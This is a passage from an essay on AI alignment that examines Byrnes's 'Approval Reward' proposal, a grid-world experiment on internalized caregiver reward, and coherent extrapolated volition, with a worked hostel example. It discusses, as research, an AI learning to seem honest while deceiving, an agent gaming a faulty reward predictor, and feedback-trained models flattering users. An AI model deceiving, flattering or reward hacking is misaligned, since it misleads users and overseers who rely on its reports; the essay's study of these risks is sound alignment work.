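Byrnes probably overstates the contrast. The pigeons presumably committed themselves to the larger reward without thinking about anybody's approval. An agent that finds rewards more tempting when they are close would have the same reason to work against its impulses. If Ngo is right that people tend to replace separate values with simpler and broader ones, an AI system might also do this while simplifying its other concepts. Byrnes allows for something similar, since an agent may discover that its goals depend on concepts that don't fit the world.

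The argument implies that sharing one mechanism with people may not be enough to give an AI system human values. The system could learn from reward and evaluate thoughts exactly as people do, but if the desires people endorse come mostly from one innate drive that it lacks, it would endorse different desires on reflection.

### Whether approval would work in a machine

Rewarding a machine for good behaviour does not give it Approval Reward. Byrnes imagines somebody secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot seems to be following the rules. He argues that the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them, and would deceive people when that was easier. *endogenous alignment* (July 2026), which endorses Byrnes's research, observes that rewards and punishments work on small children because children already have instincts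 that make them teachable.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a simple agent that could supply its own approval. It moved around a five-by-five grid with obstacles. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square. A route with six steps forward gave a total reward of 0.4 − 6 × 0.045 = +0.13 while the caregiver was present, and −0.27 after the caregiver left. An ordinary agent without this ability soon stopped going to the square after the caregiver left.

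Another agent had also learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and gave itself the predicted reward when it was alone. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. In a further test, an agent trained with one obstacle used its reward predictions to learn to cope with five.

The researchers then trained the predictor on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent received more internal reward but reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty predictor scored highly.

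A commenter on *6 reasons* worried about the same failure on a larger scale. People cannot easily edit their own sense of approval or fool others for long, but a powerful AI might be able to do both. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in such a system, but he offered no proof that it couldn't.

The grid experiment supports the worry but doesn't fully test Byrnes's idea. The predictor scored the agent's situation and moves, not its thoughts, so the agent could not have been proud of wanting to reach the square.

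Another commenter pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and that an AI might care as little about human approval. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that developers could choose whose approval counts by using software that recognises particular people. But they would have little control over how the AI won that approval. Byrnes expects that an AI would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, since people react immediately to how honest someone seems.

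For this reason, Byrnes now prefers a less direct route. A man who loves wine tends to admire people who know a lot about it, and may then take pride in becoming one of them. Similarly, an AI that strongly dislikes confusion and delights in understanding might come to take pride in being clear and honest with people. Byrnes admits the plan sounds convoluted.

Byrnes was also long unsure whether approval keeps people honest only because they might get caught. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would not face that risk. Byrnes now thinks pride in one's own honesty can survive such an imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. The question resembles the disagreement between Byrnes and Sznycer over the secret cigarette. If discomfort disappears when there is no chance of discovery, approval is a poor safeguard for a very powerful system.

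One reader suggested that Approval Reward might not need to be built in, because any intelligent agent that faces enough uncertainty would learn that it benefits from acting in ways its community approves of. Byrnes answered that an intelligent agent also learns when to drop a rule of thumb. For example, people who understand why boots are sensible in snow sometimes go out without them, and do better than people who always wear them.

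Byrnes says that language models behave, at least to some extent, as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn so much by imitating people who have it. Some researchers take this as a hopeful sign. Others think the resemblance is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful, and Byrnes takes no side. Another commenter described training on human feedback as almost pure Approval Reward training, and noted that too much of it makes a model flatter its users. We should expect flattery on Byrnes's account of the reward button, because raters reward a model for what they see it do.

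If Millidge is right, a child, like a language model, first learns to predict what people call good, and these concepts begin to motivate the child later, partly through praise. A language model has certainly learned to make these predictions. It is harder to tell from its behaviour whether later training has the same effect on it as praise has on a child, because a model that was very good at imitating someone who values honesty would behave much like one that did value it, until being honest put the model at a disadvantage.

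### What people would want after ideal reflection

An AI system could aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, instead of learning from judgements they have actually made. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for humanity as a whole in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. For Ruth, such a system would try to predict what she would think of the hostel if she knew the real risk of break-ins, had got to know the residents and had thought about it for as long as she liked. A related idea, the Long Reflection, is for humanity itself to deliberate for a long time before making any irreversible decisions.

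Byrnes objects to making "what an idealized version of us would want" an AI's goal, partly because nobody knows how to give such a complicated goal to the kind of AI that Byrnes studies. A deeper objection, in *Valence & Normativity*, is that the description may not pick out anything definite, because reflection need not settle at any particular point. In mathematics, the axioms determine which theorems somebody can prove, however they go about it, but nothing guarantees that different ways of reflecting on values will lead to the same conclusions.

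Suppose Ruth gives a consideration half its normal weight when it goes against her current view. Thinking of her cousin is worth +2 and thinking of break-ins is worth −2. If she thinks of her cousin first, she ends at 2 − 1 = +1. If she thinks of break-ins first, she ends at −2 + 1 = −1. Repeating the same thoughts in the same order takes her to +2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so further reflection widens the gap between the two outcomes.

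The result may also depend on who is reflecting. Byrnes thinks that almost everybody has the same kinds of innate drives but that their strengths vary a lot, and moral questions often set one drive against another. A neighbour who counts break-ins as −6 would end up opposing the hostel in either order, at −1 or −5. Byrnes therefore worries that the many equally plausible ways to spell out ideal reflection would give importantly different answers. The result of a Long Reflection might similarly depend on its rules of debate, and there is no obvious way to decide which rules are correct.

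Byrnes labels these worries low-confidence and doesn't think they are a reason to stop caring how the future goes. But they do make it harder to combine two common hopes, that our descendants will have room for moral growth and that the future will have plenty of friendship and play and very little suffering. If values drift from one generation to the next without improving, descendants who are free to change their values may give up the friendship and play.

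One reader first took Byrnes's argument to show that extrapolated volition doesn't work as a plan for AI, but later decided that extrapolated volition fails only for humanity as a whole and can work for an individual. Limiting the idea to one person avoids the problem that people's drives differ in strength. It doesn't solve the problem that Ruth might reach either of two answers depending on the order of her thoughts, since both answers are hers.

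A better reply uses a condition in Yudkowsky's proposal, which tells the AI to act only where the extrapolated wishes converge. If Ruth's sympathy for her cousin were worth +6, she would end up in favour of the hostel whichever thought came first, at 6 − 1 = +5 or −2 + 3 = +1. A system could try many reasonable ways of reflecting, act on the conclusions they share and leave the rest for people to decide. A future without torture or slavery, which Byrnes describes as an especially straightforward thing to want, would probably pass this test for most people. The reply is partly convincing, but somebody still has to decide which ways of reflecting are reasonable, and nobody yet knows how many conclusions those ways would share.

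How many of a person's conclusions stay the same when they reflect by different routes depends partly on whether reactions and reflective values share a mechanism. If reflection is a long series of snap assessments, the order of thoughts should often matter, because each assessment can affect the next. If people have a separate reflective process with its own standards, different routes might lead to the same conclusion more often. An AI system would then have to learn those standards from considered judgements, since quick reactions would not contain them. Even if reactions and reflective values shared a common scale, the system would still have to choose between the high value a smoker gives smoking during a craving and the low value the same smoker gives it in conversation.

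If all values come from innate drives, people whose drives have similar strengths should reach fairly similar values after enough reflection. If culture is a second source, the same person might have reached different conclusions after growing up somewhere else. If the desires people endorse come mostly from Approval Reward, an AI system would also have to predict whom they would admire by the end of that reflection. Even if Ruth learned every relevant fact about the hostel, her conclusion could depend on whether she came to admire the people who run it or the neighbour with the petition.
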